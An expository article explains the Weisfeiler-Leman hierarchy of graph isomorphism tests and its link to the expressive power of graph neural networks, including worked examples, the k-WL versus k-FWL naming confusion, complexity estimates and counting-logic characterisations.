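# The k-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy and the expressive power of graph neural networks

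## Graphs, symmetry and the colour refinement test

The Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy is a sequence of algorithms for telling graphs apart. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. The lowest algorithm, colour refinement, goes back to a 1968 paper by Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman. It colours every vertex, then repeatedly recolours each one according to the colours of its neighbours. The higher algorithms do something similar with pairs, triples and longer tuples of vertices. Since 2018, machine-learning researchers have used the hierarchy as their standard measure of graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and predict, for instance, a property of a molecule from its atoms and bonds. They use it because of a theorem that the most common kind of graph neural network can separate exactly the graphs that colour refinement can.

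### Graphs and their renumberings

A graph $G$ consists of a finite set $V$ of vertices and a set $E$ of edges, each an unordered pair of different vertices. The neighbours of a vertex $v$ form the set $N(v)$, and the degree of $v$ is the number of its neighbours. Storing a graph in a computer requires numbering its vertices from 1 to $n$. The adjacency matrix $A$ then has $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins $i$ and $j$, and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise.

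The numbering of the vertices is arbitrary. Suppose a permutation $\pi$ gives vertex $i$ the new number $\pi(i)$, and let $P$ be the matrix with a 1 in row $\pi(i)$ and column $i$, for every $i$, and zeros elsewhere. Renumbering turns the adjacency matrix $A$ into $PAP^\top$, whose entry in row $\pi(i)$ and column $\pi(j)$ is the old $A_{ij}$. Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only by a renumbering, that is, if some such $P$ turns the adjacency matrix of one into that of the other.

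A function $f$ of the adjacency matrix is invariant if renumbering leaves its value alone, and a function $F$ with one output per vertex is equivariant if renumbering the input renumbers the output in the same way:

$$f(PAP^\top)=f(A), \qquad F(PAP^\top)=P\,F(A).$$

The path 1–2–3 has 2 edges, and its list of degrees is (1, 2, 1). If we swap the numbers 1 and 2, the middle vertex becomes vertex 1. The graph still has 2 edges, because the number of edges is invariant under renumbering. The list of degrees becomes (2, 1, 1), and it is equivariant because each degree moves with its vertex. The adjacency matrix entry $A_{12}$ is neither invariant nor equivariant. It indicates whether the vertices numbered 1 and 2 are neighbours, so a network that relied on it would give the same molecule different predictions under different numberings.

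### Colour refinement and message passing

Colour refinement starts from the labels of the vertices, such as the chemical element of each atom, or from a single colour if the graph has no labels. In each round, the new colour of a vertex records its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours, which counts repeats but has no order. To compare two graphs, we run the procedure on both at once with the same colour names. If at any round some colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are not isomorphic. The procedure stops when a round does not increase the number of colours, which happens after at most as many rounds as the larger graph has vertices.

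A message-passing network has the same structure with vectors in place of colours. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, give this as a basic layer:

$$f^{(t)}(v)=\sigma\Big(f^{(t-1)}(v)\,W_1^{(t)}+\sum_{w\in N(v)}f^{(t-1)}(w)\,W_2^{(t)}\Big).$$

Here $f^{(t)}(v)$ is the vector of vertex $v$ after layer $t$, $W_1^{(t)}$ and $W_2^{(t)}$ are trainable matrices, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. In the general form, "aggr" can be any function of the multiset of neighbours' vectors, and "merge" can be any function that combines the result with the vertex's own vector.

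| | Colour refinement | Message-passing network |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $c^{(0)}(v)$, the label of $v$ | $f^{(0)}(v)$, a vector that encodes the label of $v$ |
| Update | $c^{(t)}(v)=\mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(w): w\in N(v)\}\!\!\}\big)$ | $f^{(t)}(v)=\mathrm{merge}\big(f^{(t-1)}(v),\mathrm{aggr}\{\!\!\{f^{(t-1)}(w): w\in N(v)\}\!\!\}\big)$ |
| Output for the whole graph | number of vertices of each colour | a readout, such as the sum of all final vectors |
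| Adjustable parts | none | the weights in merge and aggr |

HASH stands for any injective rule, meaning one that never gives different inputs the same new colour. Neither update uses the vertex numbers, so in both columns the vertex outputs are equivariant and the whole-graph outputs are invariant.

Machine learning researchers used colour refinement before anyone had proved its link to graph neural networks. The Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel of 2011 (Leman is also spelled Lehman) describes a graph by its colour counts, which are then passed to an ordinary classifier. The kernel's features are fixed in advance, whereas a graph neural network can adapt its features to the task during training and also accepts real-valued inputs.

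Colour refinement sometimes needs more than one round to distinguish two graphs. For example, suppose two six-vertex trees each consist of a central vertex with three legs, of lengths 1, 2 and 2 in the first tree and 1, 1 and 3 in the second. Both trees have one vertex of degree 3, two of degree 2 and three of degree 1. After one round, each vertex's colour records only its degree, so the colour counts agree. In the second round, the centre of the first tree has one neighbour of degree 1 and two of degree 2, while the centre of the second has two of degree 1 and one of degree 2. The centres therefore get different colours, and the test distinguishes the trees.

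### The 6-cycle and two triangles

Now take six vertices in a ring, and compare them with six vertices that form two separate triangles. Neither graph has labels.

- Round 0: all twelve vertices have the same colour, say $a$.
- Round 1: every vertex in either graph has exactly two neighbours, both of colour $a$. All twelve therefore get the colour $\mathrm{HASH}(a,\{\!\!\{a,a\}\!\!\})$, which can be called $b$.
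- The number of colours was one and is still one, so the procedure stops, with six vertices of colour $b$ in each graph.

Further rounds would change only the name of the colour. Yet the graphs are not isomorphic, because the ring is connected and the other graph consists of two separate triangles. Three steps around a triangle lead back to the starting vertex, while three steps around the ring lead to the opposite vertex. Colour refinement misses this difference because colours don't identify the vertices they came from.

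The same calculation applies to any two $d$-regular graphs, meaning graphs whose vertices all have degree $d$. Colour refinement cannot distinguish them if they have the same number of vertices, as *Twin Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2022) notes. It can also fail to distinguish vertices within a single graph. In Morris and colleagues' example, a graph made of a triangle and a separate 4-cycle, all seven vertices keep the same colour, so even predictions for individual vertices cannot separate those in the triangle from those in the 4-cycle.

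Vertex labels can help the test distinguish graphs that it otherwise could not. If one vertex in the ring and one in the two triangles start with a special colour, the colour counts still agree after round 1, because both graphs have one marked vertex, two neighbours of it and three other vertices. The counts differ after round 2, because the marked vertex's two neighbours are adjacent to each other in the triangle but not in the ring. How much the test's failure matters on real data therefore depends a good deal on the vertex labels.

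### The theorem that ties the two together

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the ability of message-passing networks to distinguish graphs. The upper bound is that if any message-passing network, with any choice of weights, gives two graphs different outputs, colour refinement also separates them. The lower bound is that some message-passing networks, with suitable weights and enough layers, separate every pair that colour refinement separates.

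The upper bound follows from a short induction on $t$, which shows that two vertices $v$ and $w$, in the same graph or in different ones, have equal vectors after layer $t$ whenever they have equal colours after round $t$. This holds for $t=0$ because the starting vectors encode the labels. Suppose it holds for $t-1$, and let $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after round $t$. HASH is injective, so $v$ and $w$ had the same colour after round $t-1$, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. The neighbours of $v$ can therefore be paired off with those of $w$ so that each pair shares a colour. By the induction hypothesis, the vertices in each pair have equal vectors after layer $t-1$, and so do $v$ and $w$. Merge and aggr then receive identical inputs at both vertices and return identical outputs. If two graphs have the same colour counts after the last round, they have the same multiset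 of final vectors, so any readout of that multiset gives the same output for both.

This is easy to check by hand on the ring and the two triangles. If every vertex starts with the vector $x$, the basic layer produces $\sigma(xW_1+2xW_2)$ at all twelve vertices, whatever the weights. No message-passing network can therefore count triangles on unlabelled graphs, because its output is the same for both graphs even though the ring has no triangles and the other graph has two. For the same reason, it cannot count connected components.

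The induction also holds layer by layer, so a network's depth limits which graphs it can separate. Colour refinement needs two rounds to separate the two trees above, so a single-layer network cannot separate them, whatever its weights.

For the lower bound, the network must distinguish everything that HASH distinguishes. Xu and colleagues state this condition as injectivity, meaning that neighbour aggregation and readout must give different results for different multisets. Averaging does not satisfy it. If every vertex of a triangle and of a three-vertex path starts with the same vector, the average over neighbours is that same vector at every vertex of both graphs. The two graphs therefore remain inseparable through any number of layers, although colour refinement separates them by degree in one round. The coordinatewise maximum fails on the same pair.

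Summation can distinguish different multisets of neighbour colours if the colours are encoded suitably. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for three colours, the neighbourhoods {1, 3} and {2, 2} both sum to 4. If the colours are instead (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), a vertex with two neighbours of the first colour and one of the third gets the sum (2,0,1), which gives the number of neighbours of each colour. Any linearly independent vectors would work, because their sum determines how often each one occurs. A pair of finite graphs produces only finitely many combinations of own colour and neighbour counts, so a suitable merge function can map these combinations to linearly independent vectors, and the sums in the next layer again determine the counts. Morris and colleagues show that even the basic layer given earlier is enough, provided that different labels start out as linearly independent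 vectors.

Their result is that for each labelled graph, suitable weights exist, so the weights may depend on the graph. The result can be applied to a pair of graphs by treating their disjoint union as a single graph.

### What expressive power means

A class of networks separates two graphs if some choice of weights gives them different outputs. The expressive power of the class is the set of graph pairs it can separate. This definition does not depend on training or on the size of the difference, so outputs that differ only in the tenth decimal place count as different.

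The theorem's upper bound therefore has more practical force than its lower bound. The upper bound covers all weights, including those found by training, so a message-passing network cannot learn to tell the unlabelled ring from the two triangles, however much data it is trained on. The lower bound guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent may never reach them, and a network that does separate two graphs may still put both in the wrong class. Morris and colleagues therefore write only that the networks have the same power as colour refinement "in principle".

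### The graph isomorphism problem

Xu and colleagues explain why networks are measured against a test with such visible gaps. A network that gave different outputs for any two non-isomorphic graphs would solve the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that does this for all graphs.

For graph isomorphism on $n$ vertices, a polynomial-time algorithm would run in time $\exp(O(\log n))$. Eugene Luks's 1983 bound was far worse, at $\exp(O(\sqrt{n\log n}))$, and it remained the record for over thirty years (*Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem*, 2020). *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (Babai, 2015) then reduced the time to $\exp((\log n)^{O(1)})$, where $\log n$ is raised to some fixed power. In January 2017 Harald Helfgott found a flaw in the proof. Babai withdrew the claim and repaired it within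 days, and Helfgott wrote, "I am confident that the proof is correct" (quoted in Nautilus, *Graph Isomorphism Vanquished Again*). Helfgott's own exposition gives the power of $\log n$ as 3.

In a November 2026 preprint, *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz lower the exponent of $\log n$ to 2. Their algorithm runs in time $\exp(O((\log n)^2))$, or $n^{O(\log n)}$, and in time $n^{O(\log d)}$ if no vertex has more than $d$ neighbours. It keeps the local tests and colour refinement of Babai's algorithm, but carries the progress already made on a problem into the auxiliary problems it creates. An earlier preprint by Du stated the same general bound, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz describe an infinite family of graphs on which one of its steps fails. Their proof is only weeks old, and the history of Babai's proof is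 a reason to wait for other specialists to check it.

No polynomial-time isomorphism algorithm is known for all graphs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the index of AI-written results that OpenAI released in October 2026, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including one on the complexity of Weisfeiler-Leman refinement, but no isomorphism algorithm.

The ring and the two triangles are easy to tell apart by counting connected components. Luks's methods also give a polynomial-time isomorphism test for graphs of any fixed maximum degree, which include most molecules. The limits of message passing come from its update rule, and a different rule, such as one that colours tuples of vertices, can overcome them.

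Combinatorial and logical proofs establish what such rules can separate, and simulation proofs match networks to the rules. Approximation theorems extend the results from separating graphs to computing functions. Tests on constructed graphs, results on real data and learning theory address the other question of whether trained networks use the extra power at all.

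## The k-dimensional tests and their two numbering systems

The higher tests of the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy colour pairs, triples or longer tuples of vertices, because a tuple, unlike a single vertex, shows which of its members are equal and which are adjacent. The two families of such tests, k-WL and k-FWL (F for "folklore"), differ in one step of the update rule. Researchers have used the name "k-WL" for both, so the sentence "2-WL separates the 6-cycle from two triangles" is true in some papers and false in others.

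### Colouring tuples

A $k$-tuple $\mathbf v=(v_1,\dots,v_k)$ is an ordered list of $k$ vertices in which the same vertex may appear more than once. A graph with $n$ vertices has $n^k$ of them, so the ring of six vertices has 36 pairs, including (1,1) and both (1,2) and (2,1). For $k\ge 2$, both families of tests follow the same steps:

1. Give every $k$-tuple a starting colour, its isomorphism type.
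2. Take a tuple and replace one of its entries by every vertex of the graph in turn. Do this for each of the $k$ positions, and collect the colours of the resulting tuples.
3. Give the tuple a new colour that records its old colour and the collected colours.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all tuples until a round no longer increases the number of colours.

We compare two graphs as in colour refinement, except that we count tuples of each colour instead of vertices.

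Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, define the isomorphism type by three conditions. Two tuples $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf v'$ have the same type if, for all positions $i$ and $j$,

- $v_i=v_j$ exactly when $v'_i=v'_j$,
- $v_i$ and $v_j$ are adjacent exactly when $v'_i$ and $v'_j$ are,
- $v_i$ and $v'_i$ have the same label.

In an unlabelled graph, a pair of vertices has one of three types: equal, adjacent, or different and non-adjacent. A triple has one of fifteen types. One type has all three entries equal, six have exactly two equal entries, and eight have three different vertices, one for each possible set of edges between them.

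### The two update rules

Write $\mathbf v[w/i]$ for the tuple $\mathbf v$ with its $i$-th entry replaced by the vertex $w$. The update rule of k-WL is

$$c^{(t)}(\mathbf v)=\mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v),\ \{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v[w/1]):w\in V\}\!\!\},\ \dots,\ \{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v[w/k]):w\in V\}\!\!\}\Big),$$

and the update rule of k-FWL is

$$c^{(t)}(\mathbf v)=\mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v),\ \{\!\!\{\big(c^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v[w/1]),\dots,c^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v[w/k])\big):w\in V\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

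The first rule, k-WL, collects $k$ separate multisets of colours, and the second, k-FWL, collects one multiset whose elements are $k$-tuples of colours. Both can be read from a table with one row for each vertex $w$ and one column for each position $i$, where the entry is the colour of $\mathbf v[w/i]$. k-FWL discards the order of the rows but keeps each row together. k-WL discards the order of each column separately, so it loses the information about which colours came from the same $w$. The multiset of rows determines the multiset of colours in each column, so k-FWL separates every pair of graphs that k-WL separates at the same $k\ge2$.

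Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, calls the first rule "oblivious" because it does not keep track of this context. Running k-WL on a graph amounts to running colour refinement on a larger graph whose vertices are the $k$-tuples, each labelled with its isomorphism type. An edge of kind $i$ joins two tuples if they differ only in position $i$, and colour refinement must treat the $k$ kinds of edges separately. These edges are not enough for k-FWL, which also uses information about which $k$ tuples arose from the same replacement vertex.

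For $k=1$, neither formula ever splits a colour. As Maron and colleagues point out, each would collect the colours of all vertices in the graph, which gives the same multiset for every vertex. Machine-learning papers therefore define 1-WL separately, as colour refinement. In the folklore family, *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification* (Cai, Fürer and Immerman, 1992) fixes the case $k=1$ by adding adjacency to the rule, so that the new colour of a vertex records how many neighbours and how many non-neighbours it has of each colour. Larger $k$ needs no such change, because the starting colour of a tuple such as $(w,v_2)$ already records whether $w$ and $v_2$ are adjacent.

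### Pairs in the ring and in the two triangles

The two rules give different results on the example graphs that colour refinement could not distinguish. In both graphs, the 36 ordered pairs of vertices start with three colours: 6 pairs have equal vertices ($E$), 12 have adjacent vertices ($A$) and 18 have different, non-adjacent vertices ($N$).

Under 2-WL, replacing $u$ in any pair $(u,v)$ by each of the six vertices gives one pair of colour $E$, two of colour $A$ and three of colour $N$, because $v$ has two neighbours. Replacing $v$ gives the same multiset, because $u$ also has two neighbours. Every pair in either graph therefore has the same two multisets, and no colour splits. The test stops with 6 pairs of colour $E$, 12 of colour $A$ and 18 of colour $N$ in both graphs.

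Under 2-FWL, each vertex $w$ contributes the ordered pair of colours of $(w,v)$ and $(u,w)$. The contribution is $(A,A)$ exactly when $w$ is a common neighbour of $u$ and $v$. Two adjacent vertices in the ring have no common neighbour, while two adjacent vertices in a triangle have one. The full multisets for an adjacent pair are

$$\text{ring: }\{\!\!\{(A,E),(E,A),(N,A),(A,N),(N,N),(N,N)\}\!\!\},$$
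$$\text{two triangles: }\{\!\!\{(A,E),(E,A),(A,A),(N,N),(N,N),(N,N)\}\!\!\}.$$

The 12 adjacent pairs of the two triangles get a colour that does not occur in the ring, so 2-FWL separates the graphs in its first round. The ring's non-adjacent pairs also split into two colours, because vertices two steps apart have a common neighbour and opposite vertices do not.

| Pairs after one round of 2-FWL | Ring | Two triangles |
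|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 6 |
| Adjacent, no common neighbour | 12 | 0 |
| Adjacent, one common neighbour | 0 | 12 |
| Non-adjacent, no common neighbour | 6 | 18 |
| Non-adjacent, one common neighbour | 12 | 0 |

Huang and Villar (2022), in *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants*, draw a calculation of this kind as coloured 6-by-6 matrices. They start with only two colours, because they put equal pairs in the same class as non-adjacent ones, but reach the same outcome for both tests.

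### Why k-FWL matches (k+1)-WL

k-WL can make up for its forgetfulness by using longer tuples. If $w$ is itself an entry of the tuple, the tuple's colour can hold together everything that k-FWL records about $w$. Grohe makes this precise in a lemma. Two $(k+1)$-tuples have the same (k+1)-WL colour after $t$ rounds exactly when

- they have the same isomorphism type, and
- deleting the same position from both, whichever position it is, leaves two $k$-tuples with the same k-FWL colour after $t$ rounds.

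The proof is by induction on $t$. At $t=0$ all colours are isomorphism types, and the type of a tuple determines the type of what remains after deleting an entry. Suppose the lemma holds for $t$, and let $\mathbf y$ be the $k$-tuple left after deleting the $i$-th entry of a $(k+1)$-tuple. In round $t+1$, (k+1)-WL collects the colours of all tuples formed by inserting a vertex $w$ into $\mathbf y$ at position $i$. By the induction hypothesis, each of those colours amounts to the isomorphism type of $\mathbf y$ together with $w$, plus the k-FWL colours of the $k$-tuples that remain after one deletion. Deleting $w$ gives back $\mathbf y$. Deleting another entry gives $\mathbf y$ with $w$ in place of that entry, up to a reordering that doesn't affect the argument. So for each $w$, (k+1)-WL has the same row of colours that k-FWL collects when it recolours $\mathbf y$. This holds for every position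 $i$, so the two tests obtain the same information in round $t+1$.

To compare whole graphs, we also have to pass from tuples to counts of tuples, and this step accounts for a difference of one round. Grohe's theorem, for $k\ge1$, is:

- if k-FWL separates two graphs after $t$ rounds, (k+1)-WL also separates them after $t$ rounds;
- if (k+1)-WL separates two graphs after $t$ rounds, k-FWL separates them after $t+1$ rounds.

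The first part holds because repeating the last entry of a $k$-tuple gives a $(k+1)$-tuple, so the counts of $(k+1)$-tuples contain the counts of $k$-tuples. The second part needs the extra round because $k$-FWL counts only $k$-tuples, and a difference between longer tuples can affect those counts only after the algorithm has collected the replacements.

The ring and the two triangles show this delay. The two triangles contain 12 ordered triples of mutually adjacent vertices and the ring contains none, so 3-WL separates the graphs by its starting colours. 2-FWL starts with equal colour counts for both graphs and needs one round of recolouring to separate them. If both tests run until their colours are stable, however, k-FWL and (k+1)-WL separate exactly the same pairs of graphs.

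Earlier proofs of this equivalence used logic with a limited number of variables, which also directly describes what each level can express. Grohe knew of no direct proof in print and put this one in an appendix. A year later, Huang and Villar still wrote that they knew of no explicit proof that relied only on the definitions.

### Why 1-WL and 2-WL coincide

For $k=1$, the lemma implies that the 2-WL colour of a pair is equivalent to its isomorphism type together with the 1-FWL colours of its two vertices, so 2-WL separates the same graphs as 1-FWL. It remains to compare 1-FWL with colour refinement, which counts only neighbours.

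Counting non-neighbours as well as neighbours does not separate any more graphs. The number of non-neighbours of $v$ with a given colour is the size of that colour class minus the number of neighbours of $v$ in it. If the colour counts of two graphs have agreed so far, the class sizes are the same in both, so the neighbour counts determine the non-neighbour counts. Grohe turns this into an induction and concludes that colour refinement and 1-FWL separate the same graphs after any given number of rounds.

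The two tests can still differ on single vertices from different graphs. Colour refinement gives every vertex in a 6-cycle and a 7-cycle the same colour, but 1-FWL gives the vertices of the two cycles different colours after one round, because they have different numbers of non-neighbours. Colour refinement separates the cycles as graphs only because they have different numbers of vertices.

Huang and Villar argue for the same result directly from the update rule, writing the 2-WL colour of a pair as the pair of its vertices' 1-WL colours. Strictly, the 2-WL colour must also include the pair's isomorphism type, because the ring's pairs still have three different colours even though all its vertices have the same one.

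Storing a colour for every pair therefore adds no separating power as long as the rule uses separate multisets. The first level above colour refinement is 3-WL, which is equivalent to 2-FWL. The next is 4-WL, which is equivalent to 3-FWL.

### How the tests came to have two numberings

The oldest reference Grohe knows for the idea behind colour refinement comes from chemistry. Morgan devised the method in 1965 so that the Chemical Abstracts Service could index molecules, and *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2023) describes it. The method starts by giving each atom its number of neighbours, then repeatedly replaces each atom's value with the sum of its neighbours' values until the number of different values stops growing. It is weaker than colour refinement because it ignores atom types, drops an atom's old value and adds up numbers that colour refinement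 would keep separate.

Weisfeiler and Leman's 1968 paper is usually cited for colour refinement, but according to Grohe it introduced the test on pairs, 2-FWL. Grohe credits the extension to $k$-tuples to László Babai and Rudolf Mathon. Cai and colleagues also list Faradžev and Zemlyachenko among the researchers who developed the method in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and add that two of their own group reinvented it independently. Babai coined the name "k-dim W-L".

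Weisfeiler's book contains only a simpler procedure called deep stabilization. It gives each of $k-1$ or $k-2$ chosen vertices its own colour, runs colour refinement or the pair test on the result, and repeats this for every choice of vertices. Cai and colleagues think deep stabilization is probably weaker than the full test on $k$-tuples. Weisfeiler and Leman had asked whether this kind of test, with $k$ growing slowly with the size of the graph, would solve graph isomorphism. Others conjectured that some fixed $k$ would be enough for graphs of bounded degree, but Cai and colleagues refuted this conjecture in 1992.

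All this work on $k$-tuples used the joint rule, so "k-dimensional" meant what k-FWL means now. Morris and colleagues introduced the other numbering to machine learning in 2018. They defined k-WL with separate multisets and noted that it is as powerful as the $(k-1)$-dimensional folklore test. Maron and colleagues then used the names k-WL and k-FWL together.

| | Colour refinement | $k$ separate multisets | One multiset of $k$-tuples of colours | Lowest level that separates the ring from the two triangles |
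|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 1-dim W-L | not used | k-dim W-L | 2-dim W-L |
| Grohe | colour refinement | oblivious k-WL | k-WL | 2-WL |
| Morris and colleagues | 1-WL | k-WL | folklore k-WL | 3-WL |
| Maron and colleagues | 1-WL | k-WL | k-FWL | 3-WL or 2-FWL |

The same author may use different numberings in different papers. Martin Grohe co-wrote the 2018 paper, where k-WL is the test with separate multisets, but in 2021 he used the name k-WL for the test with the joint rule. Geerts warns readers in a footnote to *The expressive power of kth-order invariant graph networks* (2020) to check which test a paper uses. The update rule is the safest guide. If the rule isn't given, a paper that treats 1-WL and 2-WL as equally powerful is using the machine-learning numbering.

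### Sets in place of tuples

To save memory on graphics processors, Morris and colleagues built their networks on a variant of k-WL that colours subsets of $k$ different vertices instead of ordered $k$-tuples, which can repeat vertices. Two subsets are neighbours if they share $k-1$ vertices, and the new colour of a subset encodes its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. A graph of 100 vertices has 1,000,000 triples but only 161,700 three-element subsets. As the graph grows, the ratio of tuples to subsets approaches $k!$, which is 6 for triples and 24 for 4-tuples.

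The set test cannot separate more graphs than k-WL, because we can obtain its multiset from k-WL's $k$ separate multisets by merging them and leaving out the original tuple and all tuples with repeated entries. Merging loses information about which position changed, so for $k=2$ the set test can fail to separate graphs that even colour refinement separates.

Colour refinement separates a star with a centre and three leaves from a triangle plus one isolated vertex in one round, since their degrees are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 2, 0. Both graphs have six two-element subsets, three adjacent and three non-adjacent, and every subset has two adjacent and two non-adjacent neighbours. No colour splits, so the colour counts stay equal and the set test cannot separate the graphs. 2-WL can, because it treats changes to the first and second entries of a pair separately. Varying the second entry of (centre,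 leaf) gives three adjacent pairs, while varying the first gives one. For an adjacent pair in the triangle, both numbers are two.

Morris and colleagues also define a local neighbourhood, which keeps a swap only if the vertex removed is adjacent to the vertex added. This version does separate the star from the other graph. Three-element subsets also separate them, because only one of the graphs contains a triangle. Still, a guarantee for k-WL does not carry over to networks that colour subsets, so Geerts matches the networks of Morris and colleagues only with the set test.

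Ignoring the order of the colours can also weaken the joint rule. Qian and Morris (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs to Solve Linear SDPs*, adapt 2-WL and 2-FWL to semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems whose unknown is a symmetric matrix. Because the matrix is symmetric, the pairs $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ stand for equal entries and should have the same colour. To ensure this, they adapt 2-FWL so that each replacement vertex contributes an unordered pair of colours. The resulting test no longer refines their adapted 2-WL, and the adapted 2-WL does not refine it either. A version with ordered pairs refines both.

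### Memory and time

k-FWL stores one colour for each of the $n^k$ tuples. To reach the same separating power with separate multisets, (k+1)-WL has to store $n^{k+1}$ colours, which is $n$ times as many.

The joint rule of k-FWL mainly saves memory, as the work per round differs much less between the two tests. k-FWL looks up $k$ colours for each tuple and each replacement vertex, which makes $k\,n^{k+1}$ look-ups. In (k+1)-WL, the multiset for position $i$ does not depend on the current entry at that position, so $n$ tuples can share it. Collecting all the multisets therefore takes $(k+1)\,n^{k+1}$ look-ups.

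Immerman and Lander's *Describing Graphs* showed in 1990 how to compute the stable colouring for k-FWL in time $O(k^2n^{k+1}\log n)$. The algorithm keeps a list of colour classes that may still split others, rather than recolouring every tuple in every round. Each time it processes a class, it spends $O(kn)$ steps per tuple. When a class splits, all the pieces except the largest go on the list. A tuple's class is therefore at most half as large each time the algorithm processes it again, which can happen at most $\log_2(n^k)=k\log_2 n$ times. Multiplying $n^k$ tuples by $kn$ steps and by $k\log n$ repetitions gives the bound.

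The table below gives the numbers for a graph with 100 vertices. The last column uses base-2 logarithms and sets the unknown constant factor to 1, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

| $k$ | Colours in k-FWL | Colours in (k+1)-WL | Subsets of size $k$ | $k^2n^{k+1}\log_2 n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 million | 4,950 | 27 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 100 million | 161,700 | 6 billion |
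| 4 | 100 million | 10 billion | 3.9 million | 1.1 trillion |

Colour refinement takes time $O((n+m)\log n)$ on a graph with $m$ edges. For 100 vertices and 100 edges, typical of a molecule of that size, the same rough calculation gives about 1,300 steps. Going from colour refinement to 2-FWL, the first real gain in separating power, therefore multiplies the work by about 20,000. Much of the difference arises because colour refinement runs along edges, and a molecule has few of them, while k-FWL goes through all tuples and all replacement vertices however sparse the graph is.

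A neural network needs even more memory because it stores a vector for each tuple instead of a single colour. If each vector has 64 four-byte numbers, one layer on a graph of 100 vertices takes 2.6 megabytes for pairs, 256 megabytes for triples and 25.6 gigabytes for 4-tuples.

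## What each level can see: logic, games and pattern counts

An update rule gives little idea of which differences between graphs a test will find. For k-FWL there are three exact descriptions of the pairs it fails to separate. Two graphs form such a pair if and only if

- they satisfy the same sentences of a logic with counting and $k+1$ variables,
- the defending player can hold out forever in a game with $k+1$ pairs of pebbles,
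- every pattern graph of treewidth at most $k$ has equally many homomorphisms into both.

All levels below are folklore levels unless the text says otherwise.

### Counting logic with k+1 variables

The logic $C_{k+1}$ has variables $x_1,\dots,x_{k+1}$, which stand for vertices. In Geerts's definition, the smallest formulas are $x_i=x_j$ (the two vertices are the same), $\mathrm{Edge}(x_i,x_j)$ (they are neighbours) and $\mathrm{Col}_c(x_i)$ (the vertex has label $c$). Larger formulas come from smaller ones through "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and counting quantifiers. The formula $\exists^{\ge r}x_i\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true for at least $r$ different choices of the vertex $x_i$. The ordinary $\exists$ is the case $r=1$, and $\forall x\,\varphi$ is short for $\neg\exists x\,\neg\varphi$. A sentence is a formula in which every variable is bound by a quantifier. The quantifier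 rank of a formula is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another.

This sentence is true exactly when a graph contains a triangle:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,\big(\mathrm{Edge}(x,y)\wedge \mathrm{Edge}(y,z)\wedge \mathrm{Edge}(x,z)\big).$$

The sentence holds in the two triangles but not in the ring. It uses three variables, so 2-FWL must separate the two graphs. No sentence with two variables can separate them, because colour refinement does not.

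Variables are scarce in this logic, and there are two ways to save them. One is counting. Grohe notes that $\forall x\,\exists^{\ge d}y\,\mathrm{Edge}(x,y)$, which requires every vertex to have degree at least $d$, needs only two variables, while the same condition without counting quantifiers needs at least $d+1$. The other is to use a variable again once its old value no longer matters. Let $\delta_1(x,y)$ mean that $x$ and $y$ are equal or adjacent. Then

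$$\delta_2(x,y)=\exists z\,(\delta_1(x,z)\wedge\delta_1(z,y)),\qquad \delta_4(x,y)=\exists z\,(\delta_2(x,z)\wedge\delta_2(z,y)),$$

and inside $\delta_2(x,z)$ the middle vertex can take the name $y$. Three variables are therefore enough for any distance, and each doubling of the distance costs one more nested quantifier. The sentence $\forall x\,\forall y\,\delta_4(x,y)$ is true in the ring and false in the two triangles, so 2-FWL also has access to the fact that only one of them is connected.

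Cai and colleagues proved in 1992 that k-FWL and the logic $C_{k+1}$ distinguish the same graphs. The proof is easiest to follow on (k+1)-WL, which separates the same graphs as k-FWL and has one tuple position for each variable in the logic. With $m=k+1$, the proof shows that two $m$-tuples have the same m-WL colour after $t$ rounds exactly when they satisfy the same $C_m$ formulas of quantifier rank at most $t$.

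At $t=0$ the colour is the isomorphism type, which settles every formula without quantifiers and nothing more. Now suppose the claim holds for $t$.

- *Equal colours give equal formulas.* A formula of rank $t+1$ combines quantifier-free parts with parts of the form $\exists^{\ge r}x_i\,\psi$, where $\psi$ has rank at most $t$. Whether $\psi$ holds for the tuple $\mathbf v[w/i]$ depends only on the colour of that tuple after $t$ rounds. The multiset that m-WL collects at position $i$ therefore fixes how many vertices $w$ make $\psi$ true.
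- *Equal formulas give equal colours.* Two finite graphs have only finitely many colours between them, and by the induction hypothesis each colour $c$ has a formula $\psi_c$ of rank at most $t$ that holds for exactly the tuples of that colour. The formula $\exists^{\ge r}x_i\,\psi_c\wedge\neg\exists^{\ge r+1}x_i\,\psi_c$ then fixes the number of replacements of colour $c$ at position $i$. Together, such formulas pin down the colour after round $t+1$.

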